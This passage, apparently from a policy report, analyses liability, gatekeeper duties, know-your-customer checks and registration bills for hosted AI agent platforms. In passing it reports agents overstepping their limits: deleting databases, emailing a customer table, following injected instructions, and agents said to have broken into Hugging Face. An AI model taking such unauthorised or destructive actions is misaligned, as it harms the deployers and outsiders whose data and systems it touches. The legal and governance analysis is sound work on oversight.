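|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Operator's check | $0.5 million | $28 million | $28.5 million |
| Deployers' lists | $3 million | $32 million | $35 million |
| Both | $3.5 million | $4 million | $7.5 million |

No single party can now prevent the leaks most cheaply on its own. If the operator paid for every leak, the deployers would have little reason to maintain their lists unless their contracts required it. If the deployers paid, the operator would build the check only if customers were willing to pay for it. Training the model might also be worthwhile. Across ten such platforms, the remaining losses would be $40 million a year, so training that cost $2 million and halved those losses would save $20 million a year.

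Calabresi's test can fail even when either party could prevent the accident alone. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, point out that the parties often don't know each other's costs, so they can't predict whom a court will hold responsible. In a simplified example, the operator could prevent a $40,000 loss by spending $25,000. If it thinks there is an even chance that a court will blame the developer instead, it expects to pay only $20,000, so it skips the precaution. The developer may reason the same way. Any care one of them takes also protects the other from being sued, so each has a reason to wait.

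Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that fines can solve this problem, because a company that skips a required precaution owes the fine whether or not an accident follows. But they assume an ideal regulator, free of problems such as industry influence. Their model also concerns people who can't negotiate beforehand, such as drivers about to collide. A platform, a developer and a deployer can agree in advance on who will do what, though the 40,000 people in the customer table have no part in it.

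The paper also considers an old rule called last clear chance, which puts responsibility on whoever had the final opportunity to prevent the accident. In the quarterly-report task, that would often be the runtime operator, because its software sends the email. But if developers and deployers expected the operator to pay, they would take less care earlier. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that splitting the loss can work better than putting it all on one party, for instance when the parties are similarly able to avoid the risk.

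### Kraakman's conditions

A thief who uses an agent to steal a customer table should obviously pay for the damage, but may be impossible to find. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should also hold liable someone who could have disrupted the wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as a dishonest company's accountant. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions, which in plainer words are:

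1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Some misuse of agents clearly meets the first condition. State-backed hackers and anonymous thieves in other countries have little to fear from a victim's lawsuit. A registered company or a dishonest analyst who misuses an agent is easier to punish directly.

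Platforms' own incentives depend on the source of the harm. A platform whose agents delete customers' databases will lose customers, so it already has a reason to prevent accidents and prompt injections. It has much less reason to stop a paying customer from stealing from an outsider. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the economics of agents that operate users' online accounts, and similarly finds that the agents' providers invest too little in safety when other people bear some of the harm.

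Kraakman's third condition is the hardest for platforms to meet. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign wrote its own orchestration software, so making hosting platforms liable wouldn't have stopped it. Cortés, who applied Kraakman's conditions to websites, noted that pirates are the first to leave YouTube when it polices piracy. Less skilled criminals may still depend on a hosted platform, and making them go elsewhere would at least slow them down.

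Detection might be fairly cheap, since a platform already handles the tool calls and often stores the transcript. The larger burden could fall on honest customers, because the platform may wrongly block them and would search their work. Kraakman included such burdens on innocent people in his assessment. Cortés adds that an established company can absorb the expense of policing its users more easily than a start-up can.

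In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman, a gatekeeper can be a bouncer, who turns away people who look bad by some simple measure, a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities, or a chaperone, who monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A runtime operator can act as a chaperone in one sense, because its software is present throughout the run. But lawyers and accountants make good chaperones because they come to know their clients' businesses, and a platform with thousands of customers may know as little about each one as an online message board knows about each of its users.

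These conditions suggest a limited case for holding platforms liable for deliberate misuse, mainly by customers who couldn't easily run agents without them. They don't apply well to overeager actions, where there is no wrongdoer to deter and Calabresi's test is more useful.

### The risk of knowing

A platform that reads traces will sometimes find evidence of harm that a victim can later use against it, while a platform that never reads them can say it didn't know about the harm.

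Early online services faced the same problem. In 1991, an American court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter in its library. The court compared CompuServe to a bookseller, who is liable only for material he knows, or has reason to know, is defamatory. Four years later, a New York court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter liability of a newspaper publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards to remove bad material. According to Zittrain, the Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less.

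In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's material. *A New Legal Framework for Online Platforms in the European Union* (2024) explains that Congress wanted to prevent companies from facing stricter liability because they had tried to stop misconduct. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) describes the protection as covering services that ignore a warning as well as those that restrict access to the material. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

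The EU gives hosts a conditional exemption from liability. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* notes that the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 only limited when other laws could make services liable. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has since taken over these exemptions. Under its Article 6, a host loses protection if it knows about illegal material and doesn't act quickly. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent has the same effect as knowledge. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose the exemption merely for investigating in good faith, and Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor.

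| What the host does | Section 230 | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and misses illegal material | Usually protected | Protected if it wasn't aware of facts that made the illegality apparent |
| Finds the material and quickly removes it | Usually protected | Protected |
| Finds the material and leaves it up | Usually protected | Loses the exemption |

A host in the EU can therefore search safely but can't ignore what it finds. This may encourage it to remove too much. *Wrongful moderation* examines how the law can push services towards over- or under-regulating what their users post.

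### Is an agent runtime a host?

Courts haven't settled whether these protections cover an agent runtime, but they probably cover only a small part of what it does. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. If a customer stores a phishing page on the platform, the operator may well be its host. But when the platform's software deletes a database or emails a customer table, the harm comes mainly from the software's action rather than from storage.

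Section 230 is similarly limited, because it protects a service only from liability for publishing what somebody else created. If an agent deleted a company's database, the company's claim wouldn't be about publication. Even for text, the operator might count as helping to create it if its software and instructions shaped what the model wrote.

If runtimes fall outside these laws, victims can sue the operators more easily, which gives operators a reason to prevent harm. But operators also lose the rules that protect hosts who search voluntarily, so they face the knowledge problem again.

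Ordinary negligence law reduces the advantage of ignorance, because a company can be liable for what it should have known. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm. The crews could have heard the weather forecast by radio. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court didn't accept common practice as an excuse. A platform that runs no checks when inexpensive ones are available could face a similar argument. Still, a warning that staff have read is worse for a company than one it never received. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, which came weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, is the kind of evidence a victim's lawyer would want.

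Operators face less risk from lawsuits over their customers' deliberate wrongdoing. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the terrorist group's accounts. In March 2026, it ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider isn't liable for copyright infringement just for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. These decisions make it safer for a platform to look at its traffic but give it less reason to act on what it finds.

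### The AI Act's three roles

The EU's AI Act is a regulation backed by fines, and it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how it divides duties among three groups. Model providers develop general-purpose models, system providers turn models into applications, and deployers use those applications. Some runtime operators don't belong to any of these groups.

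| Set-up | Model provider | Likely system provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses Anthropic's finished agent | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |
| A company uses a HubSpot agent that runs on a GPT model | OpenAI | HubSpot | The company |
| A company builds an agent with Claude and runs it on Google's service | Anthropic | The company | The company |

In the last case, Google runs the agent but has none of the three roles, though it could still have duties as a supplier. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its tools and services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This doesn't require Google to watch the agent.

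Most of the Act's strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. An amendment adopted in June 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Papers written before the change give August 2026 as the start date.

The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is hard to determine for an agent that can do almost any office work. Draft guidelines from the European Commission in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A platform that advertises an agent for "any business task" might therefore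 have trouble denying responsibility when a customer uses the agent to reject job applicants.

If a customer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, responsibility shifts to the customer, who becomes the system's provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must then share technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so providers have an obvious reason to say this.

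Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the knowledge gaps between these groups. The model provider usually has the most expertise, but it can't foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools. They also point to the United States, where software companies shifted security work onto users who had little control over the software.

### Product liability from December 2026

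The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state implements in its own law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a person harmed by an agent could have a claim against both the platform that sold it and the developer of its model.

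The Directive could give platforms a reason to monitor agents and keep records. A manufacturer that still controls a product after selling it can be liable for defects that arise later, such as those caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. A platform that deleted its traces might therefore find it harder to defend itself. An attacker's involvement, for example through prompt injection, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

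But the Directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to personal property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under it for its business database. A privacy breach isn't enough by itself, so most of the 40,000 people in the leaked customer table would need another law, possibly data protection law, which allows claims against a processor that has breached its own duties, including the duty to keep data secure.

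The Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses suing over an agent's mistakes therefore rely mostly on contracts and national negligence law.

### Can a company blame the agent?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an agent's independence could shield everyone involved from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for nothing illegal, the developer sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents themselves.

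Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A platform that runs an agent would probably count as using an AI system. It could still use other defences, such as arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the agent's action, or that the deployer was at fault for leaving an administrator's password in a file.

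Courts have begun to consider related questions, although none of these cases decides who pays for a runaway office agent:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, including a claim against Google as a supplier of a component. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could test the theory.
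- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California had already ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because its software allegedly did their work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a much larger group.
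- In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI shopping agent that entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, and an appeals court then put the order on hold.

The Workday case may be the most relevant to platforms. It suggests that a supplier is more exposed to liability when its software makes decisions for the customer than when it only supplies a tool. A platform that designs the agent and runs its loop looks more like Workday than a platform that only rents out servers for a customer's own code does.

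### How scholars would divide responsibility

Noam Kolt's article *Governing AI Agents* starts from the law on people who act for others, who must be loyal to the person they represent and stay within the authority they were given. Kolt uses these ideas to describe what can go wrong with AI agents, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and penalties, will work on software. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

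Gardhouse and colleagues, who include Kolt, draw on that article in their paper on the AI Act to suggest a practical division of responsibility. Developers should handle problems that are easier to fix once in the model, such as its tendency to produce prohibited content. The companies that build and use the agent have to keep managing risks that appear only in a particular combination of tools and surroundings. This division fits the earlier example with combined precautions, but it doesn't determine how much each company should pay after a leak.

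After an agent causes harm, Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping how each person, company and AI system contributed to it, then examining what goal the agent was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. A court would use this map to divide blame among developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users. For a hosted agent, the map would depend heavily on the trace, which the runtime operator usually holds and which may be evidence against that operator.

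Such a detailed inquiry could produce fairer judgments, but companies would find it hard to predict the result. In Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model, this uncertainty leads each party to take too little care. A short list of required precautions would be cruder, but platform operators could tell in advance what they had to do.

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on duties. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would create a registration scheme and require providers of consumer agents to act with ordinary care, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or follows an injected one.

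### What the contracts do

Contracts between businesses often determine who pays before any of these theories matter. Cloud and AI companies commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous year, as AWS has long done in its standard customer agreement. If a deployer pays a platform $60,000 a year and has a leak that costs it $4 million, such a cap limits its claim to 1.5% of the loss.

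A cap like this also weakens the platform's reason to prevent leaks. In the example with 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a leak, the platform would expect to pay at most

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$60{,}000 = \$600{,}000$$

a year, although the leaks cause $40 million of harm. If the deployers already maintained their lists, adding the operator's check would raise the share of leaks prevented from 20% to 90%. That would avoid $28 million of harm, but would save the platform only $420,000 in payments, less than the $500,000 the check costs. A platform that considered only its legal bills would leave it out. It might still build the check to keep its customers, but that reason is weakest when the victims are outsiders.

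The people listed in the customer table never agreed to the cap and can still sue the platform if the law gives them a claim. However, many contracts require the deployer to reimburse the platform for certain claims by outsiders. The Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to avoid paying an injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays.

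Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require that their contracts with agent suppliers cover security, logging, incident notification and liability. A bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches and a duty to monitor. A small business that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms.

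## Would know-your-customer rules work for agent platforms?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to identify its customers before serving them, while liability rules and contracts mostly decide who pays after a leak. Banks have followed KYC rules for decades. If agent platforms had similar duties, a thief with a stolen database password would have to show identification before an agent ran the first query.

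### What banks do

Strictly speaking, KYC means checking and understanding the customer, but people often use the term for the larger system that banks run against money laundering. In the United States, a bank has five main jobs:

1. It verifies the customer's identity. For a company, this usually includes finding the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
2. It assesses the risk and records what activity to expect. A money-transfer business gets more scrutiny than a retired teacher.
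3. It watches transactions for anything that doesn't fit, such as a café that suddenly deposits ten times its normal takings.
4. It reports suspicious activity to a unit of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer.
5. It keeps records, generally for five years, so that investigators can trace the money later.

The system is expensive. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 American banks in 2018. Together they spent about $2.4 billion a year on compliance, examined about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was also 4%. Multiplying these percentages gives about one inquiry for every 600 alerts.

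The banks had an interest in showing that the rules waste money. The number of follow-up inquiries also understates the reports' benefit, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of investigative staff at six federal agencies had used reports from financial institutions in their work. The reports are evidently useful, though most describe activity that nobody pursues.

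Penalties help explain the volume. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to file and a missed criminal costs it a $1 million fine. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will file a report whenever the probability of crime exceeds

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

At that threshold, almost every report could concern an innocent customer. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of this "crying wolf" problem, banks facing excessive fines report so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

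Banks can also avoid risk by closing accounts. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that about two thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks. The trouble was mostly delayed transfers and extra paperwork, but some charities had their accounts closed. A bank earns little from a small charity that sends money to a war zone, so it may drop the charity even if it doesn't suspect any wrongdoing. An agent platform would face the same choice with a small security firm that pays $50 a month and whose ordinary work looks like hacking.

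### From banks to cloud computing

The American government first tried to apply KYC to computing because foreign hackers were renting American servers. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for customers of cloud companies. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a KYC scheme for companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. Cloud companies would check customers whose use exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Ansari explains that Egan and Heim saw access to cloud computing as a chokepoint, much as regulators see access to banks.

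The Commerce Department published its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in January 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), it would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when certain foreign customers trained large AI models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that KYC was costly, especially for small businesses, and "ineffective at reducing abuse" at scale. A hacker could still rent a server with a stolen identity.

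The rule seems to have stalled. The AI policy database AGORA's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised it since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI-training reports. The 2021 order on identity checks remains in effect, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

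Cloud KYC has since returned through export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration has imposed KYC requirements country by country or case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China to certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

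A November rule goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips at about 15,800 units each.

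To comply with know-your-customer rules, a data centre needs to know who owns its customers and how much computing they use, but not what they are doing. An agent might steal a table of customer records with a few dollars' worth of model calls, so a size threshold that works for AI training would miss the theft.

### Could agent platforms do what cloud providers might?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play in AI regulation. It compares these roles with the existing duties of banks, and of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The paper doesn't cover services that offer ready-made models, but it notes that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. An agent platform could take on each role as follows.

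| Role | Cloud provider | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Isolates sandboxes and guards stored credentials |
| Record keeper | Records how much computing each customer uses | Keeps traces and links every run and subagent to an account |
| Verifier | Checks identity and whether a job is large-scale training | Checks identity and who approved access to each connected system |
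| Enforcer | Refuses or cuts off computing | Refuses a tool call, ends a run or closes an account |

An agent platform's records are more useful than a cloud provider's because they show individual actions, while the cloud provider may know only that a customer's servers were busy.

Verification is the difficult part. Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider could often tell training from ordinary use, and measure its size, mostly from information it already has. They focus on jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so few customers need checking. Ansari points out that KYC is harder for everyday model use, which consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. An agent platform can reduce this problem by checking the account once, but it still has to work out what the account's runs are for.

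A payment is easier to interpret than an agent's database query. It has a sender, a recipient and an amount, which the bank can compare with the customer's income and past behaviour. A query for the customer table could be part of an audit or a theft, and a thief can split the job among several accounts. Even if the platform knows its customer's legal name, it may not know whether that customer has any right to access the database.

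Some platforms also serve other businesses' users. In the chikungunya case, the platform between Anthropic and the scientists disguised the scientists' location, so verifying the platform's identity would have revealed little about the people using it. Banks have the same difficulty when they handle payments for other banks. They rely partly on those banks' customer checks and stop serving banks whose checks look poor.

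KYC also addresses only deliberate misuse by customers. A hijacked or overeager agent usually works for an honest customer who would pass an identity check, and identity checks don't apply to a model pursuing a goal of its own. For those cases, the useful parts of the banking model are monitoring and record-keeping. KYC has limits even against deliberate misuse. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including KYC-like checks, and judged that 15 already had commercial technology behind them, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own deployment.

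### Checks that already exist in 2026

Model developers already check some customers. OpenAI asks organisations that want certain models or features to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. In February it also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fewer restrictions on work that resembles hacking. Both checks follow the banking principle of matching scrutiny to risk, but customers who don't need the restricted features can avoid verification.

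Payment companies are developing "Know Your Agent" checks, meant to establish which agent is paying, for whom and within what limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents before they can make purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop confirm that a request came from an approved agent, not an ordinary bot. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that once software can start a payment, the market must be able to establish who authorised it, what limits applied and how to reconstruct it afterwards.

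Gong notes that in conventional finance, a person or institution has to open the account for an agent and go through the usual checks. Cryptocurrency networks have no such requirement, so an agent there can pay from a digital wallet that isn't linked to a legal name, which a criminal would presumably prefer.

Websites can also learn that a request comes from an agent. Under a standard called Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, so a website can check that the request came from, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Amazon has added Web Bot Auth to the browser it offers for hosted agents. When the analyst's agent fetches the page of industry figures, the website could confirm which company's runtime sent the request and complain to that company if the agent misbehaved. The signature wouldn't identify the analyst or the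 purpose of the request, and an unsigned agent can still pose as a person, as Chan predicted.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The closest thing to a federal registration scheme for agents is the AI AGENT Act, which is a bill but not yet a law. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft on 29 June and invited comments. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes it as not yet introduced because it dates from 1 July. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

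The June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the scheme in detail. It would require online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to give fair access to agents that users choose to act for them. The draft uses "platforms" to mean these services, such as the shops and social networks that agents visit, rather than the companies that run the agents.

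In return, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used this access. The provider could start registration by declaring that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate that declaration within 180 days. The definition of a provider includes people who run agents only for themselves, so hobbyists would have to register too.

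The agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user on request. It couldn't hand its authority to another company's AI system unless the user expressly agreed and that system took on the same duties. No contract could waive these requirements. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating fines.

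These duties work well against overeager agents. An agent that emptied a user's account to buy the wrong flight would probably have broken several of them. They do much less about deliberate misuse because they protect the user, and an agent that helps its user steal from a stranger is doing what the user asked. The draft would let an online service shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, but it doesn't require the provider to watch for fraud or report it. Users could also tell the agent to delete its records, which protects their privacy but would also help a thief destroy evidence.

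The bill therefore differs from bank KYC because it registers the company behind the agent but doesn't require that company to know much about its customers. The finance department's agent would mostly fall outside the bill, because a company's own database isn't a large online service.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready. It is feasible to list an agent's actions, but not yet to reliably record why it took them, and when several agents interact it can be impossible to tell which one caused a problem. Goodman also worries about putting the FTC in charge of registration now that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), has upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. A politically controlled FTC could make registration difficult for companies the President dislikes.

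Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a gap that may matter more in practice. The bill expects agents to connect through a separate interface built for them, and it doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and use the ordinary website, as many already do.

### A tiered scheme

A scheme for agent platforms could base its checks on what the agent can do. Most customers would never need to show a passport, and the platform could focus on the agents that could seriously harm outsiders. The scheme might have three tiers.

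| Tier | What the agent may do | What the platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Work in a sandbox on uploaded files, read public web pages and message only the customer | A working email address and a payment method |
| Connected | Use outside databases and accounts, and send messages to other people | The customer's identity, and approval from an administrator of each connected system |
| Sensitive | Test other organisations' security, or use models with restricted abilities | Beneficial owners, the stated purpose and permission from any organisation the agent will test |

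The administrator's approval in the middle tier has no close equivalent in banking. It checks authority, which an identity document can't establish. Web services do something similar when they ask customers to prove they control an internet domain by adding a code to its settings. A platform could ask the company whose database an agent will use for similar proof, so that a stolen database password alone wouldn't be enough.

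A hobbyist who uses an agent to sort photographs and write a small game would stay in the basic tier, which requires no ID. If the hobbyist then wanted the agent to email a newsletter to 80 members of a cycling club, that would require the connected tier, where the identity check seems excessive for such a small task. The platform could make an exception for small mailing lists. Otherwise the hobbyist may run an agent at home, and the platform would gain nothing and could no longer monitor a harmless customer.

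A hospital would easily pass a know-your-customer check because it is a registered organisation with a well-known domain and administrators who can approve each connection. But its main dangers are accidents and prompt injections, which checking its identity won't prevent. The check would help mostly by giving the platform someone to phone at any hour. It also makes a mistaken suspension less likely, which matters because closing the hospital's account could stop appointment letters and discharge summaries for thousands of patients. If one agent behaves suspiciously, the platform should pause only that agent.

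The front company says that it prepares reports for clients. It would pass the identity check because it has a valid registration, a bank account and a director with a genuine passport. Such a company isn't especially hard to set up. For a study published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

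The administrator's approval would be harder for this company to get around. It has a stolen password for another firm's database, and that firm's administrator would have to approve the connection. The check could still fail if the company has also taken over an administrator's account, or if the database is at a bare network address that doesn't reveal its owner. The company could also copy the table without an agent, upload it as an ordinary file and use the basic tier to sort the victims by wealth.

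So the scheme would stop careless thieves but only slow down careful ones, and it would probably turn away few criminals at registration. Its records would help after a victim complained, because they would link the account to a director and a payment, although the director might be someone paid to sign forms. The scheme would be more useful for giving bans a lasting effect, since a banned user would need more than a new email address to open another account.

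### Reporting suspicions to other companies

Under the banking model, the platform that caught the front company would report it. Banks send reports to the government, and American law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. Agent platforms have no general equivalent of this reporting system or its legal protection. They could tell the police, the victim or other AI companies, but communications and data protection law limits what they may disclose, and a wrongly accused customer might sue.

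Platforms can share warnings about some problems more easily than others. If a web page is hijacking agents, a platform can share the page's address with others without naming any customer. A stolen access key is also fairly easy to deal with, because the issuer can cancel it and the rightful owner will welcome that. Reporting a suspected criminal customer is much harder, because it means accusing someone, and useful details such as names and payment cards are personal data.

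Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American banks to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but not the suspicious-activity report itself. In Singapore, six large banks have exchanged details of suspicious customers since 2024 through COSMIC, a system run by the central bank. A bank can use it only after a customer's behaviour crosses set thresholds. Platforms could copy this design by sharing nothing about ordinary customers and limiting each message to a few facts, such as a fingerprint of the payment card and the kind of misuse suspected.

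Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors that agree not to serve someone may be taking part in an illegal boycott, and a shared list of bad customers could be used to hurt a rival. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but a web address or a malicious file fits that description better than a customer's name does. To reduce the legal risk, each platform should decide for itself how to handle a reported customer, and keep prices and business plans out of the exchange.

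Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A hosting platform outside the group could have useful evidence but no obvious place to send it.

### Appeals, and who gets to decide

Any scheme like this will suspend innocent people. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google reported him and closed his account, and he lost his email, phone number and years of photographs. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported in 2022. A small business whose agents handle its orders and invoices could lose even more from a similar mistake.

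A suspended customer needs to know why, but banks often can't say, because they must keep their reports of suspicious activity secret. Agent platforms should not adopt that rule in full. A hospital whose agent followed an injected instruction needs to know at once so that it can fix the problem. Platforms should withhold an explanation only when it would warn a likely criminal, and even then someone independent should be able to review the evidence.

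Warner's draft has a useful model for handling customer suspensions, although it covers disputes between online services and agent providers. A service that shut out an agent on security grounds would have to tell the provider why, report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the fault (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider could appeal, and the FTC could restore access if it found the decision arbitrary or unsupported. The reports would be public, apart from personal and sensitive business information. An agent platform could offer its own customers a similar process, with a faster version for those whose work can't wait two weeks, and let them export their data in the meantime.

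Appeals matter more when customers have few alternatives. Nearly all the commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on three families of models, so if the developers of those models and the main hosts acted on the same mistaken warning, they could exclude a business from most of the market. This would be like losing a bank account, except that the business could still use open models, which have no equivalent in banking.

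KYC could also concentrate the market. Suppose a compliance team costs any platform $2 million a year. That is $2 per customer for a platform with a million customers and $200 for one with 10,000. The smaller platform would have to raise its prices, skimp on the checks or pay a larger company to do them. Regulators could limit this by exempting basic-tier agents and letting customers reuse one identity check on several platforms.

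Large companies could also use the checks against competitors. Amazon, which sells its own shopping assistants, went to court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent. A company in that position may have real security concerns and still profit from excluding a rival. Warner's draft is meant to prevent this. It would require fair access and deny recognition to any certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or large online service. However, a body funded jointly by three such companies could still be recognised.

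## How much agent activity runs where no outside operator can watch?

Someone who fails a platform's identity check can still install a free agent on a laptop without registering anywhere. Many honest people also run their own agents to save money or keep data private. Whether anyone else can see what such an agent does depends on where its model runs and which outside services it uses.

### Who can still see a self-run agent?

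*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code with a set-up that a company runs entirely by itself, using Opencode, an open-source coding agent, and GLM, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Claude Code sends the transcript to Anthropic. The self-run set-up sends it to the company's own model server, and Opencode saves its sessions in a local database.

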